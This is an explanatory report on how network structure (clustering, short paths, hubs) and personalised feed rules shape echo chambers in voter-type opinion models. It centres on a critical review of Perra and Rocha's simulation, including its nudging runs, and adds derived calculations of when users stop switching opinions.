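# How network structure shapes algorithmic echo chambers: clustering, short paths and hubs in models of opinion change

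## Networks, filtered feeds and echo chambers: the basic ideas

An echo chamber, in the everyday sense, is a group of people who mostly hear their own opinions repeated. The idea became popular along with social media platforms, which decide what their users see. Friends and followed accounts write far more than anyone can read. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) cites a 2013 figure from Facebook that a visit to the News Feed could expose a user to 1,500 stories on average, of which the company prioritised around 300. A ranking algorithm makes that selection, and one easy way to please users is to put the posts they agree with at the top.

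In computer models, including Perra and Rocha's simulation, such filtering sorts a population into like-minded regions on some networks and hardly at all on others, even when the feed rule is the same. The networks differ in how often a person's friends know each other, how many steps separate two strangers, and how unequally contacts are spread. All three properties have exact definitions, and a network of five people is enough to illustrate them.

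### Degree, clustering and path length

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. Here the nodes are people and the links are friendships. Suppose Cleo is friends with Ana, Ben, Dev and Eva. Ana and Ben are also friends, and there are no other friendships. This network has five nodes and five links.

A person's degree, k, is their number of links. Cleo's degree is 4, Ana's and Ben's are 2, and Dev's and Eva's are 1. Every link has two ends, so the mean degree is twice the number of links divided by the number of people, here 2 × 5 / 5 = 2. Such a mean can be very misleading. Mark Newman's 2003 review of the field, *The structure and function of complex networks*, describes the degrees in most real networks as strongly skewed, with a long tail of values far above the average. Degree heterogeneity means a very unequal spread of this kind, in which many people have few links and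 a few hubs have very many.

Hubs also have disproportionate influence because many links lead to them. If we pick one of the five people at random, the chance of getting Cleo is 1 in 5, but if we pick a random link and then one of its two ends at random, the chance is 4 in 10. In general, the chance of reaching a person of degree k by following a random link is proportional to k times the share of people with that degree. Hubs therefore have a large audience in any model where people listen to a random friend.

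The clustering coefficient measures how often a person's friends know each other. For a single person i with degree kᵢ,

Cᵢ = (number of links among i's friends) / (kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)/2),

where the bottom line is the number of pairs of friends. Cleo's four friends form six pairs, and only Ana and Ben know each other, so Cleo's value is 1/6. Ana has a single pair of friends, Ben and Cleo, who do know each other, so Ana's value is 1, and so is Ben's. Dev and Eva have one friend each and hence no pairs at all; by convention they get 0. The clustering coefficient of the network is the average, (1 + 1 + 1/6 + 0 + 0)/5 = 13/30, or about 0.43.

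Another definition gives a different answer for the same five people. It takes three times the number of triangles and divides by the number of "connected triples", meaning a person together with any two of their friends. With one triangle and eight triples, the result is 3/8. The difference matters little here, but for the network of film actors who have appeared together, Newman's review lists 0.20 by the triangle count and 0.78 by the average. The average gives people with few links the same weight as everyone else, and the friends of such people often all know each other. "Clustering" below means the average, which Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz proposed.

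The average path length is the mean number of links on the shortest route between two people:

ℓ = (sum of the shortest distances over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2),

with n the number of people. The five people form ten pairs. Five pairs are direct friends, at distance 1, and the other five can reach each other through Cleo, at distance 2. So ℓ = (5 × 1 + 5 × 2)/10 = 1.5.

Real social networks tend to combine high clustering with short paths, a pattern called a "small world". Newman's review lists a network of 52,909 physicists, in which two physicists are linked if they have written a paper together. The mean degree is about 9, the clustering is 0.56, and the average path is 6.2 steps. If the same number of links were placed at random, the clustering would be under 0.0002. So a physicist's co-authors have often written papers with each other, and a short chain of co-authors still connects almost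 any two physicists.

### Building a ring, a grid and a random network with hubs

Modellers need artificial networks where they can increase one property while keeping others low, so that they can separate the effects of clustering, short paths and hubs. They mostly use three methods to build such networks.

The Watts-Strogatz network starts as a ring. In a ring of 100,000 people, each linked to the three nearest people on either side, everyone has degree 6 and there are 300,000 links. The model then goes through the links one at a time. With probability g, the rewiring probability, it moves one end of the link to a person chosen at random from the whole ring, excluding choices that would duplicate a link or tie someone to themselves. No links move at g = 0, and all of them move at g = 1.

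The clustering of the untouched ring is a matter of counting. A person's six friends form 15 pairs. The three friends on the left all know each other (3 pairs), and so do the three on the right (3 pairs). Across the middle, two friends know each other only if they sit no more than three places apart, which is true of another 3 pairs. That gives 9/15 = 0.6, in agreement with the general formula

C(0) = 3(k − 2) / (4(k − 1)) = 12/20 = 0.6 for k = 6.

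The letter k means different things in different papers. Perra and Rocha use it for the total number of friends (six here), while Newman, in his review, uses it for the number on one side (three here). His formula is therefore (3k − 3)/(4k − 2), which also gives 0.6.

Rewiring breaks a triangle unless all three of its links stay in place. Each link stays with probability 1 − g, so a triangle survives with probability (1 − g)³. Barrat and Weigt used this argument in *On the properties of small-world network models* to derive C(g) ≈ C(0)(1 − g)³, and checked it numerically. For the ring with six neighbours per node, the formula gives a clustering of 0.58 at g = 0.01, 0.44 at g = 0.1 and 0.075 at g = 0.5. At g = 1 the only triangles are those formed by chance, and the clustering is about 6/99,999.

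Path length, unlike clustering, falls sharply with a little rewiring. On the original ring, two people are at most 50,000 places apart, and 25,000 on average. One step covers at most three places, so the average path is about 25,000/3, or 8,300 steps. In general it is about N/(2k) for N people of degree k. Rewiring one link in a thousand creates about 300 shortcuts, and *The structure and function of complex networks* gives an approximate formula that puts the average path near 180 steps. With one link in a hundred rewired, the average path drops to a few dozen steps, while clustering has hardly changed. Over a wide range of intermediate rewiring, the network therefore has both high clustering and short paths, like the physicists' network.

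The second recipe is the two-dimensional lattice, or grid. Each person occupies a square on a board and has links to the people above, below, left and right. The board wraps around at its edges, so everyone has degree 4. The clustering is zero because no two of a person's neighbours are linked to each other. With 100,000 people, the board is about 316 squares on a side. The average path covers about a quarter of that distance horizontally and a quarter vertically, or about 160 steps in total.

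The third is the configuration model, which can produce hubs without any other structure. Each person starts with a chosen number of loose ends, one for each link they will have, and randomly picked pairs of ends are joined until none are left. Perra and Rocha drew the degrees from a power law, in which the share of people with degree k is proportional to k to the power −2.5, starting at k = 2. People with 20 links are then about 300 times rarer than people with 2, but they still exist, as do much larger hubs. A rule of thumb in Newman's review gives the best-connected of 100,000 people thousands of links. Two friends of the same person know each other only by chance, so clustering is close to zero, and paths are very short.

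| Network of 100,000 people | Degrees | Clustering | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, no rewiring | all 6 | 0.6 | about 8,300 |
| Ring, 1% of links rewired | nearly all close to 6 | 0.58 | a few dozen |
| Ring, every link rewired | 3 or more, mean 6 | near 0 | about 6 |
| Grid | all 4 | 0 | about 160 |
| Configuration model with power-law degrees | 2 up to thousands, mean 5.5 | about 0.001 | a handful |

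The large differences in the last column come from how fast the number of people you can reach grows with each step. In ten steps, you can reach 60 people on the ring and 220 on the grid. In a random network with six links each, each of your six friends connects you to about five new people, each of whom connects you to about five more, and within seven steps you can reach more than 100,000. Physicists describe this growth with an effective dimension, which is one for the ring, two for the grid and infinite for a random network with short paths.

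None of these networks looks much like a real platform. Rewired rings have no hubs, and the configuration model has hubs but practically no triangles, whereas real social networks usually have both. What the recipes offer is contrast. The grid has long paths without triangles, the lightly rewired ring has triangles without long paths, and comparing the fully rewired ring with the configuration model comes close to isolating the effect of hubs. (Only close, since the mean degree differs a little as well.)

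### The voter model and interface density

The voter model is the simplest rule in use for how opinions spread on a network. Everyone holds one of two opinions, and at each step a randomly chosen person adopts the opinion of one of their friends, also chosen at random. Clifford and Sudbury considered this process in 1973 as a model of species competing for territory, and Holley and Liggett gave it its present name in 1975, according to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007).

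This rule leaves out persuasion, stubbornness and memory. Someone with three friends who hold opinion A and one who holds opinion B will copy B one time in four. The rule describes real voters poorly, but it is a very good baseline because the probability that a person changes their mind equals the share of their friends who disagree with them. The users in Perra and Rocha's model follow almost the same rule, but they draw on the posts in their timeline rather than on their friends directly, so whatever the feed leaves out has no influence.

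Only a link between an A and a B can ever change anything. The share of all links that join people of opposite opinions is the interface density:

ρ = (links joining an A to a B) / (all links).

Take ten people in a ring, each with links only to the two people next to them, so that there are ten links. Let five hold A and five hold B, in this order around the ring:

A A A A A B B B B B

Two links join opposite opinions, one in the middle and one where the ring closes. So ρ = 2/10 = 0.2. Now rearrange the same ten people:

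A B A B A B A B A B

Every link joins opposites, and ρ = 1.

In the first arrangement, only the two people at each border have a neighbour who disagrees with them. The probability of picking one of these four people in a given step is 4/10, and the person picked then copies the disagreeing neighbour half the time, so the probability of a change is 0.2. This equals the interface density, as it does in any network where everyone has the same degree. When a change happens, the border moves one place, with equal probability towards A or B. In the second arrangement, the person picked always switches.

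Castellano, Vilone and Vespignani, in *Incomplete ordering of the voter model on small-world networks*, use 1/ρ to measure the average size of like-minded regions, called domains. In the first arrangement, this gives 1/0.2 = 5, which is correct. A domain is a compact part of the network whose members are linked to one another and hold the same opinion. Domains can grow, shrink and disappear as the copying continues.

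An interface density should be compared with the value expected by chance. *Local and global ordering dynamics in multi-state voter models* (2022) gives this value as 2·n_A·n_B / (N(N − 1)) when people with opinions A and B are placed at random in the network, where n_A and n_B are the numbers holding each opinion. For five against five, that is 50/90, or 0.56. For a large population, it is 0.5 if opinion splits evenly and 0.18 if it splits 90 to 10. A measured density of 0.18 in the second case is therefore not by itself a sign of domains, since random placement gives the same value when so few people hold the minority opinion.

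### Domains, even splits and filtered feeds

Discussions of echo chambers often conflate three things that can vary separately: how many people hold each opinion, where those people are in the network, and what their feeds show them.

Consider two copies of the unrewired ring of 100,000 people with six links each, both with 50,000 people holding A and 50,000 holding B. In the first copy, the opinions alternate in blocks of 100 people. Six links cross each of the 1,000 borders between blocks, so 6,000 of the 300,000 links join people who disagree, and the interface density is 0.02. In each block, 94 of the 100 people agree with all six of their friends. In the second copy, the opinions are scattered at random. The interface density is about 0.5, and the chance that a person agrees with all six friends is one half to the sixth power, or less than 2%.

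An opinion poll would return the same result for both populations, even though almost everyone in the first lives among people who agree with them and almost nobody in the second does. Conversely, a shift from 50-50 to 90-10 does not by itself show that echo chambers have formed. With B at 90% and everyone scattered at random, about 53% of B holders would have six friends who all agree with them, without any clustering of opinion.

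A user may see only posts they agree with because the feed hides opposing posts or because all their friends agree. For example, a user who holds A might have ten friends, five on each side, each with one new post, and a timeline with room for five posts. A preference filter, a feed rule that shows posts matching the user's current opinion first, fills all five places with A, although the user's friends and the whole population are evenly split. If the same user were in the middle of one of the hundred-person blocks from the first ring, the timeline would contain only A even without the filter, because no friend would have written anything else.

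So a one-sided timeline does not show whether the filter or the friends caused it. A filter might well produce domains over time by hiding posts from friends who would have changed people's minds. The simulations test whether it does, and treating the hidden posts themselves as proof would be circular.

### Where "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" come from

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced "echo chamber" in a 2001 book, and the entrepreneur and activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. Pariser opened with the example of two friends with similar politics who both searched for "BP" during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got news, and the other got information for investors. Neither term began as a technical one, and Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, objects that neither writer ever gave a clear definition, so researchers had to supply their own. If one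 team reports strong evidence of filter bubbles and another reports none, they may have measured different things.

Bruns suggests that an echo chamber arises when a group of people prefer to *connect* with each other and exclude outsiders, and a filter bubble when they prefer to *communicate* with each other and exclude outsiders. Neither definition involves algorithms. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a filter bubble as the narrowing range of views that a personalised feed presents, an echo chamber as dense connections among like-minded people, and polarisation as a division of the whole population into camps. These definitions are close to the separation between feeds, domains and opinion shares. They are more useful than Bruns's for questions about ranking algorithms because they distinguish what the algorithm does from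 its suspected effects.

Definitions that come with a formula differ too. In *Opinion dynamics*, a long review of the physics literature, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) characterise echo chambers by a high correlation between a person's opinion and the average opinion of their neighbours. With A scored as +1 and B as −1, the correlation is 0.77 in the ten-person ring with two blocks and −1 in the alternating ring. The measure ignores feeds, so if opinions are scattered at random, the correlation stays near zero even when a preference filter hides every opposing post. The review also distinguishes echo chambers from mere segregation of the network, in which people form tight groups but their opinions do not line up with those groups.

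Other definitions add conditions. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026) requires homogeneity, segregation and reinforcement, and notes that existing measures barely consider reinforcement. *JECHO* (2026), which presents a method for detecting echo chambers in large networks, requires uniform opinions, structural isolation, and opinions far from the population's average. In a model with only two opinions, whether a region meets that last condition depends on how the population splits. If it splits evenly, A and B are equally far from the average, so all regions are equally "extreme". If it splits 90 to 10, the average lies close to the majority opinion, and a sealed-off region of the majority can fail the test while an otherwise identical region of the minority passes.

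Perra and Rocha define an echo chamber more plainly, as a compact domain of like-minded people, whatever their opinion and however common it is elsewhere. This report uses that definition except where a study has its own. The definition leaves out hostility, extremity and whether anyone's belief has grown firmer, so one can count echo chambers the same way on a ring, a grid or a random network.

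## The main simulation: five networks and four feed rules

Perra and Rocha simulated opinion change on five networks under four feed rules. They ran each combination from an even split of opinion and from a minority of 20%. They released a preprint in November 2018, and *Scientific Reports* published the final version in May 2019. The main numbers are the same in both, but the final version adds longer runs and a clearer statement of what counts as evidence of an echo chamber.

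### How users post, read and change their minds

The model has 100,000 users, who hold opinion A or B and keep the same friends throughout. At the start, the opinions are distributed at random over the network. In each time step, a user becomes active with a fixed personal probability, p. An active user first sends a post with their current opinion to all their friends, then reads their own timeline and chooses an opinion again. If 30% of the posts in the timeline favour A, the user adopts A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7.

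Some users are far more active than others. Perra and Rocha drew p from a power law between 0.01 and 1, with the frequency of each value proportional to p^−1.5. The mean is 0.1, so an average user chooses an opinion 50 times in 500 steps. But half of all users are active less than once in 30 steps, while the roughly 5% with p above 0.5 write about a third of all posts. A friend who posts constantly can fill several places in a timeline, and so has more influence than a quiet one.

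Between a user's active moments, posts collect in a hidden list. It contains everything the user's friends have posted since the user was last active, plus the posts from the user's previous timeline. A feed rule picks at most 20 posts from this list as the new timeline, and the model deletes the others. There are four rules:

- random: any 20 posts from the list (the reference case);
- oldest first: the 20 posts that friends wrote earliest;
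- newest first: the 20 latest posts;
- preference: posts that match the user's current opinion, then opposing posts if places remain.

If a list has 40 posts, 8 for A and 32 for B, the random rule shows an average of 4 A posts and 16 B posts, whatever the user believes. The preference filter shows a B holder 20 B posts, but it shows an A holder all 8 A posts and fills the remaining places with 12 B posts. The same filter can therefore show a member of the majority only posts they agree with and a member of the minority mostly posts they disagree with.

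Under the oldest-first rule, posts carried over from one timeline to the next are older than anything that arrives later, so by these definitions a timeline never changes once it holds 20 posts. Someone with six friends receives 0.6 posts per step on average, so their timeline fills up after about 33 steps. From then on, they keep choosing an opinion from the same 20 posts, which date from the beginning of the run.

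### Which networks to compare

The five networks are three versions of the ring (with none, 1% or all of its links rewired), the grid, and the configuration model. The unrewired ring and the ring with 1% rewiring differ almost only in path length, so comparing them isolates the effect of shortcuts. Comparing the ring with 1% rewiring to the fully rewired ring shows the effect of clustering, because the fully rewired ring has the same number of links but almost no triangles. The configuration model differs from the fully rewired ring mainly in having hubs.

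Comparing the ring with 1% rewiring to the fully rewired ring does not isolate the effect of clustering, because full rewiring removes the triangles and also scatters your friends' friends over the whole network. With 1% rewiring, there are about 3,000 shortcuts with 6,000 ends, or one end for every 17 people. Between these ends, a friend of your friend is still only a few places along the ring from you. The grid helps separate the two effects because it has no triangles but keeps people's contacts close together. If domains form on the grid, triangles cannot be their only cause.

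In their conclusions, Perra and Rocha call the high clustering of the rings "topological correlations" and the closeness of contacts on the grid "spatial correlations".

### Counting like-minded neighbourhoods

For their main measure, Perra and Rocha computed the share of each user's friends who held opinion A at step 500 and sorted users into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. They then divided the number of users in each bin by the number in that bin at the start of the run, so a ratio of 1 means no change. When domains form, more users have friends who nearly all hold A or nearly all hold B, so the ratio rises in the two outermost bins. The plots average 100 runs and include users of both opinions. According to the supplement to the final version, separate plots for A holders and B holders look very similar.

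Dividing by the starting value sensibly corrects for agreement that arises by chance, but it gives the ratio a different scale on each network. At a 50-50 start, the chance that all of a user's friends hold A is one in 64 for a user with six friends and one in four for a user with two. About half of the people in the configuration model have only two friends. The next table gives the share of users whose friends all hold A at a random start, and the largest ratio possible if the population then separated completely into two equal halves.

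| Network | All friends hold A, 50-50 start | Ratio after complete separation | All friends hold A, 20-80 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 0% or 1% rewired | 1.6% | 32 | 0.006% |
| Ring, every link rewired | 2.8% | 18 | 0.07% |
| Grid | 6.3% | 8 | 0.16% |
| Configuration model | about 15% | about 3 | about 2% |

A ratio of 5 would be a mild effect on the clustered rings and a strong one on the grid, and the configuration model could hardly reach it. Comparisons among the three rings are fairly safe because they have the same mean degree. Comparing the rings with the grid, or isolating the effect of hubs, requires more care. The interface density would have been a better common scale, since it starts at 0.5 on every network when opinion splits evenly.

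The measure also includes only a person's direct neighbours, so it gives the same result whether six agreeing friends belong to a domain of ten people or of ten thousand. Perra and Rocha considered definitions based on the opinions within whole communities, but left them for future work because they need more computing time and depend on the algorithm that finds the communities.

### Starting from an even split

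From a 50-50 start, the average share of each opinion stayed around 50% on all the networks under all four rules. The model treats A and B identically, so the average over many runs would be about 50% even if each opinion won outright in half of them. The plotted average therefore can't show whether individual runs stayed near 50%, although big swings within 500 steps are unlikely in a population of 100,000.

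The final positions of people with each opinion are more informative. Strong domains formed on the two clustered rings, where the preference filter had the largest effect. Weaker domains formed on the grid. On the fully rewired ring, the preference filter produced only two small spikes, at "no friends hold A" and "all friends hold A". On the configuration model, the distribution at step 500 looked like the random one at the start.

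The domains on the grid rule out the simplest explanation, that everything depends on triangles. The grid result may look weak partly because of the measure, since the ratio can reach at most 8 on the grid but 32 on the clustered rings. That limit does not explain the result on the fully rewired ring, where the ratio could have risen to about 18 but barely moved. The contrast between this ring and the clustered rings is therefore the most convincing in the study, although it does not show whether the triangles or the closeness of contacts caused the difference.

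Shortcuts made no visible difference as long as clustering was high. The ring with 1% rewiring developed strong domains just as the unrewired ring did, even though its average path is hundreds of times shorter. The 2026 article *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* lists the absence of shortcuts among the features that generally favour echo chambers in Perra and Rocha's simulation. That description fits the grid and the fully rewired ring, but not the two clustered rings, at least up to step 500.

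The evidence on hubs is more limited, consisting of two small spikes on one network and none on another, and the configuration model's ratio has little room to rise. Perra and Rocha write in their abstract that heterogeneity reduces the tendency towards echo chambers, but in their results they give it only a "slightly stronger potential" to hamper them than equal contact numbers have. In *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure*, Peralta, Neri and colleagues (2021) summarise the simulation with similar caution, writing that heterogeneity "tends to decrease" polarisation. With the even start, heterogeneity seems to have only a small effect.

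Domains also formed on the clustered rings under the other three rules, including the random one. The random rule ignores opinions, so personalisation cannot explain those domains. People copied posts written by the people around them, and on a ring this is enough to make neighbours more alike. The measure compares step 500 with the start, so it attributes to the feed some of the change that the network would have produced anyway. Comparing the preference filter with the random feed on the same network is the right way to measure the effect of personalisation. With 20-post timelines, the filter has the larger effect, but Perra and Rocha don't say by how much.

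### Starting with a minority of 20%

When A started with 20% of the population, it kept about 20% under the random, oldest-first and newest-first rules. Under the preference filter, it shrank on every network, mostly within the first 200 steps. At step 500, its share was 6% on the fully rewired ring, 8% on the configuration model and 9% on the clustered rings and the grid.

To see why only the preference filter has this effect, suppose everyone has the list of 8 A posts and 32 B posts. Under the random rule, an A holder switches with probability 0.8 and a B holder with probability 0.2. There are four times as many B holders, so the flows cancel, with 16% of the population leaving A (0.2 × 0.8) and 16% joining it (0.8 × 0.2). Under the preference filter, an A holder switches with probability 12/20 = 0.6 and a B holder never does, so 12% of the population leaves A (0.2 × 0.6) and nobody joins.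 The losses stop before A dies out because A holders who don't switch keep their A posts and collect more, until their timelines contain nothing else.

In a population of 100,000, the minority fell from 20,000 people to 6,000 on the fully rewired ring, 8,000 with hubs and 9,000 on the other networks. So the filter removed at least 11,000 people from the minority on every network, and the choice of network changed the result by at most 3,000. Perra and Rocha attribute the difference of 2,000 between the fully rewired ring and the network with hubs to the hubs, which limit how well the algorithm can hide the minority opinion, but they did not test this mechanism separately.

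As the minority shrank, more people had no A friends. Some of this increase would occur even if opinions were scattered at random, so not all of these neighbourhoods are new echo chambers. When A falls from 20% to 6%, the chance that six randomly chosen friends all hold B rises from 26% to 69%. Dividing by the value at the start of the run does not correct for this, because that value reflects the original 20-80 split.

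On networks with high clustering, the number of echo chambers for the minority opinion, A, was two orders of magnitude larger than at the start, and on the grid it was about six times larger. Perra and Rocha conclude that compact domains help the less common opinion survive.

Comparing the hundredfold rise on the clustered rings with the sixfold rise on the grid exaggerates the gap between them. At the start, only about 6 people in 100,000 on a clustered ring have six friends who all hold A, and a rise of about a hundredfold brings that to roughly 640. On the grid, about 160 start with four friends who all hold A, and a sixfold rise brings that to 960. The grid therefore ends with at least as many all-A neighbourhoods. The rise on the rings still deserves attention because six like-minded friends are harder to find than four, but the two multiples are a poor guide to how much more clustering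 matters than closeness.

It is also unclear how much of the hundredfold rise is due to the preference filter, because the published text doesn't specify the feed rule behind that number. It does report that neighbourhoods with some A friends became rarer on all networks under the preference filter. The supplement to Perra and Rocha's preprint, which describes runs from the same 20-80 start, reports that the minority's echo chambers were stronger under the random and newest-first rules. If the hundredfold rise occurred under one of those rules, the largest effect in the study was not caused by matching posts to opinions.

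The three other rules also produced relatively more neighbourhoods around the minority on the fully rewired ring, and the oldest-first rule produced the most. This happened less on the configuration model. The only explanation offered is a speculation that the rules somehow interact with equal contact numbers.

### When the platform inserts an opinion

In another set of runs, the platform replaces a random fraction z of the posts shown to each user with posts for A, whatever the user's friends have written. Perra and Rocha call this "nudging", although users in the model cannot tell an inserted post from a friend's.

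With z = 0.1, two posts in a timeline of 20 come from the platform. That was enough for opinion A, starting from 20%, to become dominant after 100 to 150 steps and to reach almost the entire population by step 500. The outcome was the same on all networks and under all feed rules. The random feed spread the inserted opinion most effectively, and the oldest-first feed was clearly the slowest from an even start. The preference filter was in between.

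This strong effect is less surprising given how users choose their opinions. They give no weight to the opinion they already hold, so a user who sees two A posts and 18 B posts has a 10% chance of adopting A each time, while the platform keeps promoting A whatever users think. Under the random rule, gains and losses would balance if the inserted posts didn't constantly push opinion toward A. Inserted posts can also stay in the hidden list for the next timeline, which may be why even the oldest-first timelines eventually turned to A.

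Another measure was how long it took for every user to adopt A, with runs stopped after 10,000 steps. The network affected this time most when few posts were inserted. With z = 0.05, or one inserted post per timeline, the fully rewired ring reached unanimity sooner than the other networks, with or without hubs. The preference filter was slower than the random and newest-first rules, especially on the clustered rings and the grid, where domains of B holders shielded their members from the inserted opinion. From z = 0.15 upwards, the exact value of z and the initial split made little difference, except under the oldest-first rule.

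So domains can slow a platform's attempt to bring all users to the same opinion. If the attempt succeeds, all users have like-minded friends and one-sided timelines, and the measure of friends' opinions is heavily concentrated at 100% A, even though there are no longer separate camps.

The value of z reported for the plot of friends' opinions is doubtful. The published version gives z = 0.01, or one inserted post in every five timelines, and reports that B was almost extinct by step 500. Perra and Rocha's preprint has the same kind of plot but gives no separate value for it, and the surrounding runs use z = 0.1. Either a very small push is enough to nearly eliminate B, or 0.01 is a misprint. Any claim about "minimal" nudging is safer if it relies on the runs with one or two inserted posts per timeline.

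A platform can also favour one opinion without inserting anything. In Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez's *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias* (2021), the feed hides friends who disagree with them from holders of one opinion more often than from holders of the other. In that model too, a strong enough imbalance can determine the population's final opinion.

### Shorter timelines, equal activity and smaller minorities

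A timeline of 20 posts is long for someone with six friends, so Perra and Rocha repeated the runs with timelines of 5 and 50 posts. The general pattern across networks stayed the same, with domains on the clustered rings and the grid and little or nothing on the other two networks. But the ranking of the feed rules changed. With only 5 posts, the random and newest-first feeds produced stronger domains on the clustered rings than the preference filter did.

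The authors explain this with the extreme case of a timeline that has room for one post. Suppose a user who holds B has five friends who hold A and one who holds B, and each friend has written one post. The random rule shows an A post five times out of six, so the user will probably join the local majority soon. The preference filter shows the single B post, so the user stays with B and the neighbourhood doesn't become uniformly A, as it otherwise would. In a longer timeline, the filter has only one B post to show and fills the remaining places with A posts, so the user is likely to switch to A.

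Personalisation can thus weaken echo chambers, in the sense of compact domains, while making each person's timeline more one-sided. Which effect is stronger depends on how long the timeline is compared with the number of friends. Facebook prioritised about 300 stories per visit in 2013, so timeline length and number of friends may be similar for a user with a few hundred friends. That is closer to the runs with 5 posts than to the main runs with 20, so the preference filter's lead in the main runs may not generalise.

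The population-wide shares were less sensitive to timeline length. With timelines of 5 posts, the preference filter was still the only rule that reduced a 20% minority. The reduction was still largest in the fully rewired ring, but the other networks' advantage over it was smaller than with 20 posts.

Unequal activity was not essential to these results. When all users had the same activation probability of 0.1, shares again did not shift from an even start, domains again formed on the clustered rings, and the minority again lost most on the fully rewired ring. The very active users in the main runs are a second source of unequal influence besides the hubs, but the hub result does not depend on them.

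Finally, Perra and Rocha tried starting minorities of 10% and 1%. The preference filter reduced both, but both survived. Perra and Rocha point to chance in the users' decisions. Somebody who sees mostly B posts may still choose A, which a strict majority rule would not allow.

### What the model leaves out

Users in the simulation never unfollow anyone. Perra and Rocha expect that people would drop friends who constantly disagree with them, which would probably contribute to opinion bubbles. This omission is serious because Starnini and colleagues describe opinions and links evolving together as a key mechanism behind echo chambers. In some of the models they review, individual biases produce echo chambers without any technological or social filter. With a fixed network, we can see how clustering or hubs affect opinions, but not how opinions change the clustering or the hubs.

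The users are also unusually easy to persuade. Real people may need to see an opinion repeatedly before they adopt it, and Perra and Rocha suggest that such resistance could delay changes or make the prevailing opinion less likely to switch. Resistance could also affect the domains. Starnini and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Botte and co-workers in which stubborn individuals reduce the echo-chamber effect. The results of the inserted-opinion runs probably depend heavily on users being so easy to persuade, since one post in twenty would not sway a more resistant population as readily.

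In the model, all friends have equal influence except that those who post more often have more, although a close relative may well influence someone more than a distant acquaintance. The feed rules do not use the popularity of posts or the user's longer history, both of which real platforms can use. The networks also lack communities, contacts that change over time, and more complicated correlations among links.

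The paper also calls for a mathematical analysis of the model to support the impression that opinions settle quickly and remain stable. The longer runs in the final version support that impression for the population-wide shares. It is less certain that the domains settle too, because a plot of friends' opinions at step 500 shows a single moment, and domains that are still growing can look much like domains that have stopped.

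## What a preference filter does to the way people change their minds

Domains stop growing when the people at their borders stop changing their minds. Under the random feed, these people never stop completely, because a user with one dissenting friend will eventually see that friend's posts and may copy them. The preference filter changes which posts users see but not the rule for copying them. This can reduce a user's chance of switching to zero, and because of how the model stores posts, the chance then stays at zero.

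### From a proportion to a threshold

Suppose a user's hidden list contains M posts that match their opinion and D posts that oppose it. The timeline has Q places, and the list has at least Q posts. The random feed shows both kinds in proportion on average, so the chance of switching is D/(M + D). The preference filter places the matching posts first and leaves only the remaining places to opposing posts, so the chance of switching is

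max(0, Q − M)/Q.

When Q = 20 and there are 12 matching and 18 opposing posts, the random feed gives a 60% chance of switching (18/30). The preference filter shows all 12 matching posts and 8 of the opposing ones, which gives a 40% chance (8/20). With 20 matching posts, the chance is zero, however many opposing posts there are.

| Matching posts in a list of 30 | Chance of switching, random feed | Chance of switching, preference filter |
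|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 80% | 70% |
| 12 | 60% | 40% |
| 18 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 0% |
| 24 | 20% | 0% |

The formula for the filter does not include the number of opposing posts. With 12 matching posts, the chance of switching is 40% whether there are 18 opposing posts or 180, while under the random feed it would rise from 60% to 94%. The absolute number of supporting posts protects an opinion, and someone with many friends can receive enough of them even in a small minority. With 1,000 friends of average activity, a user receives about 100 posts in each time step. If one friend in five agrees with the user, 20 of those posts match and fill the timeline in a single step. A user with six friends and the same share agreeing would need about 170 steps to receive as many. This may partly explain why the minority lost less on the network with hubs than on the fully rewired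 ring.

When the list has fewer than Q posts, they all fit and the filter changes nothing. Most users are in this situation at the start of a run.

### Users who can never switch again

Perra and Rocha point out that the filter can reduce a majority user's chance of switching to zero by removing the other opinion from view. Their rules also imply that a user whose timeline is full of matching posts can never switch again, a stronger result that is derived here and that they do not report.

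A user who holds B and has 20 B posts in their timeline chooses B with certainty. The model carries those 20 posts over into the user's next list and adds whatever friends have written since. The filter puts B posts first, so the new timeline again has 20 of them, and this repeats at every later visit. We can call such a user frozen.

To estimate how quickly people freeze, consider a user of average activity with six equally active friends, three on each side. About six posts arrive between visits, three of each kind. If the timeline has 12 matching posts, the user has a 40% chance of switching. If the user stays, the chance falls to 25% at the next visit, with 15 matching posts, then to 10%, and then to zero. The chance of never switching is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 40%. A user who does switch doesn't start over, because the posts that opposed their old opinion match their new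 one. From a timeline of ten A posts and ten B posts, freezing takes about six visits on average, or 60 time steps. Filling the timeline initially takes another 33 or so steps, so a typical user would freeze after roughly 100 steps.

This is a rough estimate, and users whose friends seldom post would take longer, but it fits the simulation, where the minority's losses under the preference filter came mostly in the first 200 steps. Users who hold A freeze in the same way, even if all their friends have switched to B. Once everyone has frozen, domains can no longer grow, so under this one feed rule a plot of friends' opinions at a late step should show a final state, while under the random feed it shows a process still under way.

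Freezing also helps explain why the filter produced weaker domains than the random feed on the clustered rings when timelines had only 5 posts. Five matching posts are enough to freeze a user, so users can freeze before neighbours have had much time to become alike. After that, only a post that the platform inserts can change a frozen user's mind.

The filter hides posts from our average user only because old posts carry over. If the model showed each post only once, this user would have six new posts for 20 places, and all six would fit. So for users with few friends, the permanence comes from old posts that stay in view, some of them by friends who have since changed their minds. I don't expect this part of the model to apply to a platform whose feed consists mainly of new posts.

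### Hiding opposing friends with a fixed probability

The theory that Peralta and colleagues develop in *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure* has neither timelines nor stored posts. Each time a person considers changing their mind, the platform hides each friend who disagrees with them with probability b, and it never hides a friend who agrees. If a share x of the friends disagree, a share (1 − b)x remains visible out of a total of 1 − bx, so the person perceives a share of

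(1 − b)x / (1 − bx).

If a person has ten friends, six of them opposed, and b = 0.5, the filter leaves about three opponents and four supporters visible. The person then sees 43% of their friends (3/7) as opposed, instead of 60%. The formula is exact only for people with very many friends. For someone with six friends, three of them opposed, and the same b, the formula gives a 33% chance of copying an opponent, while averaging over all the ways friends can be hidden gives 31%.

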